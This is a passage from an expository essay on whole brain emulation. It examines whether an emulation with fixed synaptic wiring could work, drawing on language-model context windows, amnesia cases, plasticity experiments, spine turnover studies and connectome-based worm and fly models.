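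These claims need different evidence. Watching synapses appear in a living brain supports the claim that c must change, but it gives no reason to think an adult's wiring isn't worth copying. Most of that wiring lasts longer than a month, so a scan would not go out of date as quickly as it would if all the wiring were replaced monthly. If the learning program is what matters, that counts against scanning adults as a route to machine intelligence. It doesn't show that a scanned adult with a working G would fail, since the copy would have both the program and its results.

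### How the 2008 roadmap treated learning

Sandberg and Bostrom rated a list of complications by how likely an emulation was to need them and how hard they would be to implement. They describe the ratings as informal. Four of the complications relate to memory and learning.

| Feature | Needed? | Difficulty if needed |
|---|---|---|
| Synaptic adaptation | Very likely | Minor: a few extra variables and parameters per synapse |
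| Unknown neurotransmitters and neuromodulators | Very likely | Minor: similar to the known ones |
| Neurogenesis and remodelling | Somewhat likely | Medium: models of cell growth and mechanics |
| Activity at the moment of scanning | Very unlikely | Profound: would rule out most proposed scanning methods |

In the roadmap, "synaptic adaptation" means only short-term synaptic change, which is part of x in the notation here. The list has no row for long-term changes in synaptic strength, so its top row does not show that learning is a minor problem.

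The roadmap's chapter on neural simulation reaches much less settled conclusions about those changes. About 200 kinds of molecule take part in synaptic plasticity, but much of this chemistry may be redundant, because parallel pathways may carry out the same few core functions, such as starting a change and maintaining it. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it very likely that a single number per synapse would be too simple and that a handful of variables would cover most of what experimenters had observed. They did not know whether a model would have to include the full chain of reactions, or the genes that neurons switch on during long-term learning.

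The rating for new neurons and remodelling covers two processes. Neurogenesis, the birth of neurons, continues in a few regions of the adult brain but takes more than a week. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore thought builders could probably ignore it in an emulation meant to run faithfully for only a few days, without truly long-term memory or adaptation. That would leave out new cells but not changes in synapses, so it isn't a precedent for freezing the wiring. They considered the remodelling of dendrites and synapses likely to matter for learning even in an adult. Simulating it would require a geometric model of each stretch of dendrite, but little computing compared with simulating firing.

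The 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition describes the activity rule as probably tractable and the rules that update the brain over hours and days as the critical uncertainty. Engineers can separate training from use in an artificial network, but in a brain the two happen together. The memo predicts that an emulation with frozen weights would behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes.

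The roadmap and the memo disagree partly because they address different questions. The roadmap's ratings estimate how hard a feature would be to emulate once someone knew what to program, while the memo is about how anyone would find that out. The memo's best reasons for pessimism are that a destructive scan can capture each brain only once, and that rules that fit laboratory stimulation may fail under natural activity.

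The memo also argues that learning is more delicate than activity. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedative, impair the formation of memories, while people who have lost large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and talk. An emulation with a slightly wrong G might therefore stay coherent but drift, like a person on long-term medication. The comparison gives this argument limited support, because an injury leaves the surviving cells following their normal rules, whereas a drug alters cells throughout the brain. Benzodiazepines also work by strengthening the response of inhibitory receptors, which is a change to F. Their effect shows that disturbing the activity rule can disturb memory, not that the learning rule is more fragile. The problem of measurement remains whether or not the memo is right about this.

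### Machines that work with fixed weights

Large language models are the best counterexample to the argument. Their weights change during training but stay fixed in ordinary use, so in the terms above, G is then switched off. Yet these models now do work that takes skilled people hours.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with a time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. The curve is p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, the human time at which the chance of success is one half. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026)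 reported that public models were quickly getting better at skills relevant to AI research, and that their abilities were becoming harder to measure. The horizon on METR's original tasks had doubled every four months, according to a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October, agents in the company's own research completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. A person working on a six-hour task relies in the afternoon on memories formed that morning. The agents do such tasks without any change to their models' weights, so lasting changes in w cannot be necessary for long, skilled work in general.

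Models do less well on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the results useful, as Newsroom America also reports. The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily after that. Premise 1 still fails as it stands, because even two hours is far longer than anyone could work without forming a memory.

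### How a context window stores new information

A language model holds what it has learned during a task in its context window, the text it can take into account at once. This text includes the instructions, any documents or program output the model has received, and everything it has written so far. Some models' windows can hold hundreds of thousands of words.

The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As the model processes a token, each layer computes two lists of numbers from it, a key and a value, and usually keeps them in memory. The key works somewhat like a file's label and the value like its contents. For a later token, the model computes a third list, a query, compares it with all the stored keys, and averages the values, giving the most weight to those whose keys match best. This lets a fact on page 3 affect a sentence on page 300. The keys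 and values belong to x, since they come from running F on the input, and w never changes.

This x differs from a brain's in that it grows. Each token adds new keys and values, and the earlier ones remain exactly as they were until the software discards them. In a simplified version of the mechanism, which leaves out the step that turns matches into proportions, the result of a query q is:

Σ vᵢ(kᵢ · q) = (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q = Mq

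M is a matrix that changes by vkᵀ with each new token. Mathematically it is a second set of weights, and its update has the form of Hebb's rule, by which a connection grows stronger when the units it joins are active together. Real models use the full version, so the match is only approximate. It still suggests an explanation for the missing G, which is that the model's designers froze the first set of weights and supplied a second that can be written to instantly.

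Models depend heavily on this store. A chain of thought is text in which a model works through a problem before answering, and so adds its intermediate results to the context. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that, without one, frontier models such as GPT-5.5 have 50% reliability on questions that take people about three minutes. The tasks differ from those in OpenAI's estimates, so comparing the results can't show exactly how much writing things down helps. But a gap between minutes and hours is hard to explain unless much of the longer work depends on text the model can look back at.

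### Whether a brain has anything similar

The closest equivalent in a brain is working memory, which holds far less. In the letter experiment that Block relies on, people could report only three or four of the twelve letters they had just seen. Working memory also loses its contents when attention moves elsewhere, whereas a model still has the keys and values for an early page after reading a hundred more. Short-term changes in synapses add a little storage but fade within seconds.

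People can remember what they read an hour ago largely because synapses changed while they were reading, especially in and around the hippocampus. The brain's quick memory store is therefore part of w, and an emulation with fixed wiring lacks it. An engineer would have to freeze a language model's weights and delete all but the last few words of its context to put it in the same position.

Developers also train a language model to work well with frozen weights and a long context, whereas a brain developed with G running all the time and nothing has prepared it to work without G.

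Premise 1 therefore needs rewording. Human-level work requires a way to store new information and use it later, but not necessarily a change in long-term weights. The argument still holds for brains, given premise 2 about where a brain stores such information, but it covers only this kind of machine, not intelligence in general.

The easy way to give an emulation a context window of its own is to let it take notes, as people with poor memories do and as AI agents do when a task outgrows their context. Notes would help with appointments, names and partial results. But the emulation would have to read them through its simulated eyes at reading speed, and it might have forgotten the top of a long page by the time it reached the bottom. Each time, it would also have to know that the notes were its own and that it could trust them. Notes are also a poor substitute for skills such as playing the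 violin, which are hard to learn from a book.

A more thorough solution would feed stored information directly into the emulated activity, much as a model's layers read old keys and values. Its designers would have to know how the brain represents a fact and which neurons should receive it. Emulation was supposed to make that kind of understanding unnecessary, and such understanding might be no easier to obtain than G.

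### What a fixed-wiring emulation could still do

An emulation that forgets everything could still be useful for short jobs, because its operators could restart it repeatedly from the same state. The scan would not capture activity, so they would first have to bring the emulation into a stable waking state. They could then save x along with w and begin every run from there. They could also explain a task to it, save the state while it still remembered the explanation, and start a thousand copies from that point. The explanation would have to fit in working memory.

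Neuroscience would probably gain the most. An experimenter could run the same brain twice from an identical state, change one receptor or silence one group of cells in the second run, and attribute any difference beyond the model's own noise to that change, which is impossible with a living animal. Sandberg and Bostrom expected virtual test animals to be in demand for medical research. Emulations with fixed wiring would be enough to test drugs that act within minutes. They wouldn't help with drugs whose benefits take weeks to appear, such as most antidepressants, if those benefits depend on changes in w.

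A frozen copy could also show whether a scan had captured old memories. One of the roadmap's milestones is the emulation of an insect or snail that can learn. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest training the animal before the scan and checking whether the emulation still gives the trained response. That check needs no new learning, so it would work with G switched off and test the scanned strengths separately from any learning rule.

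People could ask a fixed-wiring emulation of a human about events the person remembered, or ask an emulated expert for an opinion on a case that takes a few minutes to describe. Each answer would be independent of earlier ones, which a human witness or consultant can't offer. But a language model would be good enough for ordinary short questions, and it retains much more of the conversation. The emulation would be worth the effort mainly when someone wanted a particular person's memories or judgement.

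The data behind a frozen copy could later be used to run a learning emulation, provided the scan had recorded everything that G acts on, because w at the moment of scanning is the same whatever G turns out to be. A scan of only wiring and synaptic strengths might not have recorded enough, because whether a synapse changes can depend on its chemistry as well as its size. Nobody could rescan the brain for the missing data, since it would have been destroyed.

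## What experiments on living brains show about rewiring

### People who cannot form new lasting memories

The closest medical example of a human brain with fixed wiring is severe anterograde amnesia, to which Sandberg and Bostrom compare an emulation without synaptic change. The best-known patient was Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. until he died in 2008. In 1953, when Molaison was 27, the surgeon William Scoville removed much of the hippocampus and some neighbouring tissue from both sides of his brain to try to stop his epileptic seizures. The seizures became rarer, but Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events.

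Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner described the case in 1957. Molaison had a slightly above-average IQ of 112. He spoke normally, remembered his childhood, and could keep a short string of digits in mind as long as nothing distracted him, but he forgot conversations within minutes. In the 1960s he fixed cigarette lighters to cardboard display frames at a rehabilitation centre. Although he went there every weekday, he could not describe the place or the job. An intelligence test consists of short problems that can be solved without remembering the previous hour, so a frozen copy of a clever person might pass one easily and still be unable to hold an ordinary job.

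Molaison did learn some things. Milner had him trace the outline of a star while watching his hand in a mirror. He improved over three days of practice, although each day he thought he had never tried it before. He could also draw the floor plan of a house he had moved into after the operation. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people who had had hippocampal damage since birth or childhood. They could not reliably remember what they had done that day, yet they had gone to ordinary schools, and their speech, reading and factual knowledge were low-average to average.

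Such patients are an imperfect model of a fixed-wiring emulation. Molaison lost tissue, but the synapses in the remaining tissue could still change, and his progress at mirror drawing presumably depended on that. A frozen copy would have all its tissue but no lasting plasticity. It should remember the weeks before the scan better than Molaison remembered the time before his operation, because he had also lost memories from some of the preceding years. But it could not learn mirror drawing or get used to a simulated body, so it would learn less than he did.

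### Strengthening and weakening synapses

Animal experiments show what changes in the parts of the brain that studies of patients have identified as storing new events. In 1973 Timothy Bliss and Terje Lømo sent brief trains of rapid pulses into the hippocampus of anaesthetised rabbits. In 15 of 18 rabbits, the response to later single pulses stayed larger than before for between half an hour and ten hours. Neuroscientists call this lasting increase long-term potentiation. Slow, steady pulses have the opposite effect, long-term depression, which Serena Dudek and Mark Bear produced in slices of rat hippocampus in 1992.

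The order of spikes matters too. In 1998, Guo-qiang Bi and Mu-ming Poo reported that a synapse between neurons in a dish grew stronger when the sending cell repeatedly fired up to 20 milliseconds before the receiving cell, and weaker when it fired up to 20 milliseconds after. *Wired together, change together* describes a related effect in the hippocampus, where millisecond patterns of spikes had a lasting influence on how well spikes passed between excitatory and inhibitory cells.

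But most of what an animal has to learn involves events more than milliseconds apart. For example, a mouse that finds food at the end of a corridor passed the entrance several seconds earlier.

### One event that changes a cell

The hippocampus contains place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in one particular spot, called the cell's place field. A process called behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity can give a cell a place field after the animal passes through the spot once. It begins with a plateau potential, an unusually long surge of voltage in the cell's dendrites. Inputs active within a few seconds before or after the surge change in strength, even if the cell was silent when they arrived.

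In *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations*, Milstein, Li and colleagues (2021) triggered such surges by passing current into 24 place cells while mice ran on a circular treadmill. In most of the 26 attempts, the cell's field moved towards the spot where the mouse had received the current, and the new peak lay about 20 centimetres from that spot on average. Inputs from around that spot grew stronger, while those from the old field grew weaker. The researchers then raised or lowered the cells' voltage and found that this did not determine the direction of the change. They inferred a rule in which weak inputs gain strength and strong ones lose it, unlike Hebb's rule, which requires the two connected cells to be active together.

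To find out what had changed, Fan, Kim and colleagues did the same with light (*All-optical physiology resolves a synaptic basis for behavioral timescale plasticity*, 2023). They stimulated 32 cells for 0.3 seconds each time a mouse reached a chosen point in a virtual corridor, over 20 trials, and 25 of the cells became place cells. Of ten cells checked a day later, six still responded to the chosen point. The cells fired as readily as before for a given stimulus, but signals from the neighbouring CA2 and CA3 regions had become stronger, so the new information was stored in synapses.

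Place fields also form this way without help from experimenters. *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations* reports that silent cells acquired fields abruptly, in a single lap, as mice learned. The process depends on CaMKII, an enzyme that stays active for a while after the calcium signal that switches it on. In *A critical role for CaMKII in behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) found that the process was severely impaired in mice with a mutation that speeds up the enzyme's signalling. People may learn about as fast, since human concept cells, which respond to a particular person or thing, can develop within seconds to minutes, according to *Population sparseness determines strength of Hebbian plasticity for maximal memory lifetime*.

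Nobody yet knows how widely the brain uses this kind of plasticity. *The grand challenge in cellular neurophysiology*, a 2026 overview, lists as open questions whether it occurs outside the CA1 region of the hippocampus and when it takes precedence over Hebbian rules. It may also overlap with Hebbian plasticity. In *Irregular and bursty neuronal firing extend spike-timing dependent plasticity window*, Dembitskaya, Valtcheva and colleagues (2026) report that the irregular firing of real neurons can stretch the millisecond window of spike-timing plasticity to behavioural timescales. A few spikes can trigger one form of spike-timing plasticity in the striatum, a region involved in habits and actions, and *Striatal endocannabinoids drive one-shot learning* connects this form with learning from a single experience.

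A mouse may need fresh plasticity to use what it has already learned. Vaidya, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Formation of an expanding memory representation in the hippocampus*, followed 2,511 hippocampal neurons in ten mice for a week as the mice learned where on a treadmill to expect a reward. Of the place cells active on the first day, about 35% had a place field in the same location the next day, and about 6% kept it all week. The stable group grew during the week, and the larger its share of the active cells, the better the mice performed. But even stable cells responded weakly at the start of each day. Most then showed another large calcium signal, of the kind that accompanies a plateau potential, and afterwards fired strongly and reliably. Vaidya and colleagues conclude that the hippocampus stores the memory mainly by making cells more likely to form the same fields again, and much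 less by permanently strengthening synapses.

If they are right, freezing the wiring would stop new learning and also prevent the brain from restoring some of what it had already learned. A frozen copy of one of these mice would enter the familiar track with the faint place fields it has at the start of the day and could never strengthen them. It would not be completely lost, because about half of the stable cells already met the criteria for a place cell before the day's plasticity. Vaidya and colleagues also inferred that plasticity from calcium signals rather than measuring the synapses. And old memories may not need the hippocampus to rebuild them, since Molaison could recall his childhood without most of his hippocampus.

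### Spines that come and go

Synapses can also appear and disappear. Researchers can track synapses on dendritic spines by making neurons fluorescent and imaging the same stretch of dendrite through a small window on different days. In *Chronic 2P-STED imaging reveals high turnover of dendritic spines in the hippocampus*, Pfeiffer, Poll and colleagues (2018) used this method in three mice, with a microscope sharp enough to separate crowded spines. Four days after the first session, 61% of the original spines were still there. New spines had replaced the lost ones at the same rate, so the total hardly changed.

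Cortical spines last much longer. *Learning-Dependent Dendritic Spine Plasticity Is Reduced in the Aged Mouse Cortex* gives figures for the motor cortex in mice with and without two days of practice at staying on a rotating rod. Young animals lose more spines than they gain as their brains prune surplus connections, according to the review *Dendritic Spine Plasticity*.

| Region and animals | Interval | Spines lost | New spines | Source |
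|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus, adult mice | 2 days | 21–25% | 20–22% | Pfeiffer and colleagues |
| Motor cortex, adult mice, untrained | 2 days | 3.1% | 3.1% | *Learning-Dependent Dendritic Spine Plasticity Is Reduced in the Aged Mouse Cortex* |
| Motor cortex, adult mice, trained | 2 days | 3.5% | 7.1% | *Learning-Dependent Dendritic Spine Plasticity Is Reduced in the Aged Mouse Cortex* |
| Several cortical areas, juvenile mice | 2 weeks | 13–20% | 5–8% | *Dendritic Spine Plasticity* |

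On these figures the hippocampus loses spines about seven times as fast as the motor cortex. Part of the difference comes from the microscopes, because small spines turn over fastest and ordinary microscopes miss many of them. When Pfeiffer and colleagues used an ordinary two-photon microscope, they saw about 25% of hippocampal spines disappear in four days, still roughly four times the rate in the motor cortex. Nearly all such counts come from mice, although *Stability and dynamics of dendritic spines in macaque prefrontal cortex* applies the method to four monkeys.

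Most adult cortical spines last for months. *Actin Cytoskeleton Role in the Maintenance of Neuronal Morphology and Long-Term Memory* cites evidence of this from the visual and auditory cortex of mice, and notes that many of these long-lived spines keep changing in size. Connections in an adult cortex therefore last much longer than their particular strengths. Fauth and colleagues describe evidence for a stable backbone of large, old synapses, around which smaller, younger ones form and disappear. Axons and dendrites barely move under ordinary conditions, so a new synapse can form only where two branches already pass close together. This supports the idea that a model could keep a fairly short list of possible connections.

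Learning changes the turnover. In the adult mice on the rotating rod, training more than doubled the share of new spines. In old mice it raised the share only from 3.3% to 4.0%, and the difference was not statistically clear. When rodents learn to reach for food, their spines change in two phases, according to *Cortical Plasticity during Motor Learning and Recovery after Ischemic Stroke*. New spines begin to appear within an hour of the first session and accumulate for up to four days, and animals that form more of them learn better. From about day 5 to day 16, extra pruning returns the total to its starting level, but spines from the first phase tend to survive. Training also affects the sending side of the synapse. *Structural dynamics and stability of corticocortical and thalamocortical axon terminals* reports that mice in training lost fewer of the terminals that reach the motor cortex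 from the thalamus.

Those results are correlations, but one experiment tested the cause. Akiko Hayashi-Takagi, Haruo Kasai and colleagues gave mice a light-sensitive protein that collects in recently strengthened spines and makes them shrink under blue light. As *Miniaturized Technologies for Enhancement of Motor Plasticity* recounts, mice that had learned to stay on the rod forgot the skill after the light treatment and soon fell off, so the skill must have depended on those spines. Some of the spines were new and others were old ones that had grown, so the experiment shows that learning needs changes in strength or wiring, but it doesn't show that learning needs new wiring.

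Learning does not always add synapses. When mice learn to fear a signal, they lose spines in the frontal association cortex, and when they unlearn the fear, they gain some. A model that could only add connections would not reproduce this loss.

### Neurons that change while behaviour does not

Firing patterns can also change without any obvious learning, which neuroscientists call representational drift. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (Rule, Loback and colleagues, 2020) analysed recordings from mice that had already mastered a virtual T-shaped maze. Within two weeks, 60% of the parietal cortex neurons with strong preferences for particular places had changed those preferences, and within 30 days 80% had, but the mice kept performing as before.

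Drift raises the question of how the rest of the brain keeps reading the signals correctly. Rule and colleagues trained a decoder to estimate a mouse's position from a weighted sum of its neurons' activity, much as a downstream neuron might. A decoder fitted to one day's data was less accurate on other days. A single decoder fitted to all the days at once worked somewhat better than it would have if the drift were random. Changing its weights by about 12 to 25% per session, a plausible amount for synapses to change, was enough to match decoders fitted afresh each day.

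Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, recorded more than 110,000 neurons in six mice that walked round a figure-of-eight maze over 47 days. The correlation between the activity patterns for the same spot fell from 0.47 in neighbouring sessions to 0.12 in the most distant ones. Four cortical regions drifted together, and the relations between the patterns for different places persisted while individual neurons changed. The researchers moved the reward to the other side of the maze after the tenth session, so some of the change between the most distant sessions may reflect new learning, but the decline remained after they corrected for changes in the animals' behaviour.

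Drift does not necessarily mean that the brain is rewiring. In *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity*, Haimerl and Machens (2025) built a model of 2,592 neurons in which each cell's firing threshold varied slightly from day to day while every synapse stayed the same. Neurons dropped out, came back and shifted their preferences about as much as they do in experiments, yet a fixed set of output weights could still recover the signal. Some apparent drift may also come from changes in how animals sample a stimulus, according to *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*. *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex* reports that the same neurons in the visual cortex can respond stably to one kind of stimulus while their responses to natural scenes drift.

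Drift caused by synapses is no problem for an emulation with fixed wiring, because freezing the wiring stops both the drift and the need to compensate for it. But if the builders of a learning emulation reproduced the drift in one region and not the changes that let other regions keep up, its old skills could decay even if the scan was accurate. Whether drift is worth reproducing depends on what it is for. *Memory engram stability and flexibility* lists suggestions including that it is a nuisance, that it helps with continual learning, and that it marks when each memory formed.

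### Chemical traces that last for hours

Some learning connects events hours apart. A rat that tastes something new and later feels sick will avoid that taste afterward. In *A molecular mechanism underlying gustatory memory trace for an association*, Adaikkan and Rosenblum (2015) let rats drink a saccharin solution and, 1 to 20 hours later, injected them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. The rats learned the aversion across gaps of up to 8 hours but not 20. The aversion was stronger and took longer to fade after gaps of 1 to 3 hours than after gaps of 4 to 8. Adaikkan and Rosenblum concluded that the taste leaves two traces, a strong one that lasts about three hours and a weak one that lasts up to eight.

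The researchers located the strong trace in the insular cortex, which handles taste. The new taste activated CaMKII there, the same enzyme that place cells need, from half an hour to about three hours after the drink. Blocking the enzyme 25 minutes after the drink weakened the aversion. Blocking it after two hours had no clear effect, but a drug that blocked AMPA receptors, which carry most fast excitatory signals, still weakened the aversion at that point. So the enzyme probably sets up the trace by adding receptors to synapses, and the receptors then maintain it. At four hours neither drug made any difference, which leaves the weak trace unexplained. Even the early treatments did not abolish the learning.

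Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025), in *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, recorded neurons in the central amygdala of mice that became sick 30 minutes after drinking a new flavour. The flavour activated 34% of the neurons, but almost all of these quietened when the mice stopped drinking, so continued firing probably doesn't explain how the brain links the flavour to the sickness. Nausea signals from the hindbrain later reactivated mainly the flavour's neurons. The more strongly a neuron responded to those signals, the more strongly it responded to the flavour on a later day. Fleming, Pauli and colleagues (2026), in *A cholinergic eligibility trace facilitates amygdala plasticity in flavour avoidance learning*, identified acetylcholine as part of the link. Hindbrain cells release it in the amygdala during both the drink and the sickness, and key signs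 of the plasticity disappear without it.

The chemical marks behind taste aversion last for hours in a cell or synapse, far longer than activity (x in the earlier notation), but they fade too soon to count as lasting changes in w. A learning rule would need extra variables for them. An experimenter who stimulated a neuron in the insular cortex for ten minutes and looked for an immediate change could miss these marks. An emulation doing office work would have little use for taste aversion, but nobody knows how much other learning depends on similar marks.

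### Genes, excitability and sleep

*The Insula and Taste Learning* (Yiannakas and Rosenblum, 2017) reviews studies in which taste memory depended on the insular cortex making new proteins. In one experiment that Adaikkan and Rosenblum cite, a drug that stops protein synthesis disrupted taste learning when rats received it within three hours of the taste, but not at four hours. New tastes also change which genes the region's cells switch on, according to *Taste Processing*.

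Neurons can change outside their synapses too. They adjust their excitability by making or moving ion channels, and *The grand challenge in cellular neurophysiology* reports that they can also switch to a different neurotransmitter. Fan and colleagues found no change in excitability when place cells formed, so such a change evidently isn't part of every kind of learning. But the Haimerl and Machens model shows how much a small shift in thresholds can alter a network's activity, so modellers can't safely treat excitability as constant for weeks.

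Sleep seems to affect both the growth and the trimming of synapses. In 2014 Guang Yang, Wen-Biao Gan and colleagues found that sleep after training on a rotating rod helped mice form new spines on particular branches of neurons in the motor cortex. Neurons that had been active in training became active again during sleep, and disrupting this reactivation prevented the growth. In 2017 Luisa de Vivo, Chiara Cirelli, Giulio Tononi and colleagues measured nearly 7,000 synapses in the mouse cortex and found that the area of contact between the two sides of a synapse was about 18% smaller after sleep than after waking. One explanation is that sleep scales synapses back after a day of strengthening while preserving selected changes. If so, an emulation that learns would have to sleep, or its builders would have to find another way to scale back its synapses while preserving those changes.

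### Which changes matter over minutes, days and years

The patients provide the best evidence about tasks that take a few minutes. Molaison's IQ suggests that reasoning, language and old knowledge can work without the hippocampus's rapid storage, as long as the task fits in working memory. His other synapses kept changing, so his case can't show that a brain without any plasticity would stay coherent. The weak morning responses of place cells are a reason to suspect that performance would be somewhat worse even on short tasks.

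Over hours and days, rapid changes in the strength of hippocampal synapses seem indispensable, since people who lose them cannot keep track of an ordinary job. An emulation would need these changes and some version of the processes that determine which of them last. It is less clear whether it would need new synapses this soon. New spines form during motor learning, but existing spines also grow larger at the same time. An experiment that blocked new spines without affecting changes in strength would help answer the question, but it is hard to do because the same protein scaffold, actin, gives a spine both its size and its stability.

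The case for rewiring is stronger for learning that takes years, though it is indirect. The young people with early hippocampal damage acquired language and general knowledge through slower learning elsewhere in the brain, presumably in the cortex. Learning forms new spines there, and some of them persist. But nobody has followed individual synapses in a person learning a profession, so we don't know how much of that learning depends on new connections.

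Much of the turnover is probably not learning. Fauth and colleagues report that synapses come and go even when experimenters block neural activity, and that no one can predict exactly where or when the next one will form. The spines involved are mostly small and therefore weak. An emulation could perhaps replace this turnover with random changes at the right rate. Leaving it out would be riskier, because random changes may let a network try out alternative connections.

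Some changes that mainly keep neural activity normal may matter even to an emulation that never learns. When experimenters silence neurons for more than about eight hours, the neurons often grow extra spines, and when activity stays too high, they tend to lose some. Both responses push activity back towards its usual level. Some studies of long silencing, however, found a loss of spines instead. A scan would misjudge many synaptic strengths, and an emulation with fixed wiring would keep those errors, which might leave some circuits silent and others close to a seizure. A rule that adjusted synapses to restore normal activity could partly correct this, so builders might want to include one even in a copy meant only to answer questions about the past.

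## Simulations that keep the wiring fixed

Several groups have built brain models whose connections stay fixed during a run. These models are the best available test of how much a wiring map and an activity rule can reproduce without a learning rule. To judge them, it helps to know which parameters the modellers measured, fitted or assumed, because a model with enough fitted parameters can behave realistically even if its wiring is wrong.

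### Forty years with a map of the worm

An adult hermaphrodite of the roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published a map of the connections between them in 1986. Biologists now have about ten complete worm maps, covering both sexes and five stages of development, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. But nobody has been able to predict a worm's behaviour from a map alone.

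Such a map shows how many synapses connect two neurons, but not how strong they are, and often not whether they excite or inhibit. Modellers also can't simply use the standard equations for spiking cells, because most of the worm's neurons seem to respond with smoothly varying voltages instead of spikes.

Some of the worm's signals do not pass through synapses. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head while recording the others, and measured how signals travel between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The results often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because neurons release neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that can drift to cells the sender has no synapse with. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, and biologists have found 461 pairings of a peptide with a receptor that responds to it. Most act slowly,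 but some take effect within seconds, so even a short simulation may need to include them.

Attempts to emulate the worm's 302 neurons have failed so far mostly for lack of data. Experimenters can still record only about half of those neurons at once. People often cite the failure as evidence that emulating the 86 billion neurons of a human brain won't work, but the missing data is a more likely explanation than the number of neurons. The worm does show that a small nervous system isn't necessarily easy to model.

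The best-known attempt to model the worm *C. elegans* is OpenWorm, an open-science project to simulate the whole animal. The overview paper *OpenWorm* describes how project members combined a model of the worm's body in fluid or gel with software for building networks of neurons. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) points out that early versions were largely open-loop, meaning the neurons drove the body but received little sensory feedback from it.

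In BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, sensory neurons respond to a virtual environment, motor neurons drive the muscles of a three-dimensional body, and the body's movement changes what the sensory neurons detect. The virtual worm zigzags towards an attractive substance, much as real worms do. Zhao and colleagues took the neurons' shapes and connections from biological data, but they had to fit the strengths of the connections to reproduce the correlations between neurons' activity in recordings from living worms.

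BAAIWorm includes only 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, those that matter for sensing and crawling, and covers one kind of behaviour. Many different sets of connection strengths could have matched the recordings, so a realistic crawl doesn't show that the modellers found the worm's actual strengths. A living worm also learns which smells go with food and which with harm, but a model with constant connection strengths can't learn this.

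### A simple model of the whole fly brain

The fruit fly has hundreds of times as many neurons as the worm, yet modellers have had more success with it. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons from FlyWire, a map of an adult female's brain with about 50 million synaptic connections. They gave every neuron the same activity rule, known as leaky integrate-and-fire:

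dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is its resting value of −52 millivolts, and g is the input it has recently received. When a partner neuron spikes, g changes by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two, rising if the partner is excitatory and falling if it is inhibitory. g then decays with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds, and v leaks back towards V_rest with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds. If v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron spikes and v returns to V_rest. Under these equations, about 160 excitatory synapses have to act at the same moment to make a resting neuron spike.

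The synapse counts came from the map, and the electrical constants came from earlier work on flies. Software had predicted each neuron's neurotransmitter, which determined whether it excites or inhibits others. Shiu and colleagues had only one free parameter, the 0.275 millivolts, and did not train the model. But they assumed that all neurons work alike and stay silent until something drives them, and they left out electrical synapses, long-range neuropeptides and internal states such as hunger.

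Their main test was feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the mouthpart it feeds with. Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and watched MN9, a motor neuron that helps lift the proboscis. MN9 fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths, keeping the same overall mix of strong and weak connections, MN9 fired in only 1 run out of 100, so the response depended on the fly's actual wiring.

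Shiu and colleagues tested the model against living flies by using light to activate 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and recording whether the flies extended the proboscis. The model was right about 101 types, but only 14 caused extension, so answering "no" every time would have been right about 92. It is more informative that the model identified 10 of those 14 types and wrongly picked one other. Across all 164 predictions that the team could check, 91% were right, or 84% if this large screen is left out.

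Some of the correct predictions were not obvious from the map. Earlier work had suggested that taste neurons carrying a receptor called Ir94e attract flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model they suppressed MN9 instead, though not enough to block the response to strong sugar. Shiu and colleagues activated these neurons in living flies and found the same. They also tested two groups of touch neurons in the antennae, both of which have many synapses onto a neuron that triggers grooming (103 from one group and 78 from the other). The model predicted that only the first group would activate it strongly, and recordings confirmed this. Three inhibitory neurons in the model seem to cancel the second group's effect, so reading off the direct connections alone would have given the wrong answer.

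Most of the errors come from things the model leaves out. A neuron type called Phantom makes living flies extend the proboscis, possibly by silencing another inhibitory neuron. The model's neurons are all silent to begin with, so silencing one has no effect. Another type, Usnea, matters for feeding but did nothing in the model. When Shiu and colleagues disabled a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides, flies behaved as if Usnea had been switched off. This suggests that Usnea works partly through neuropeptides, which the model doesn't include. Shiu and colleagues also warn that the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate.

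### Fixing the wiring and training the rest

*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) used a similar map but had a computer search for the missing numbers. It modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. The team pieced together the connections among 64 cell types from partial maps and assumed that the same pattern repeats across the eye. The resulting model had 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections.

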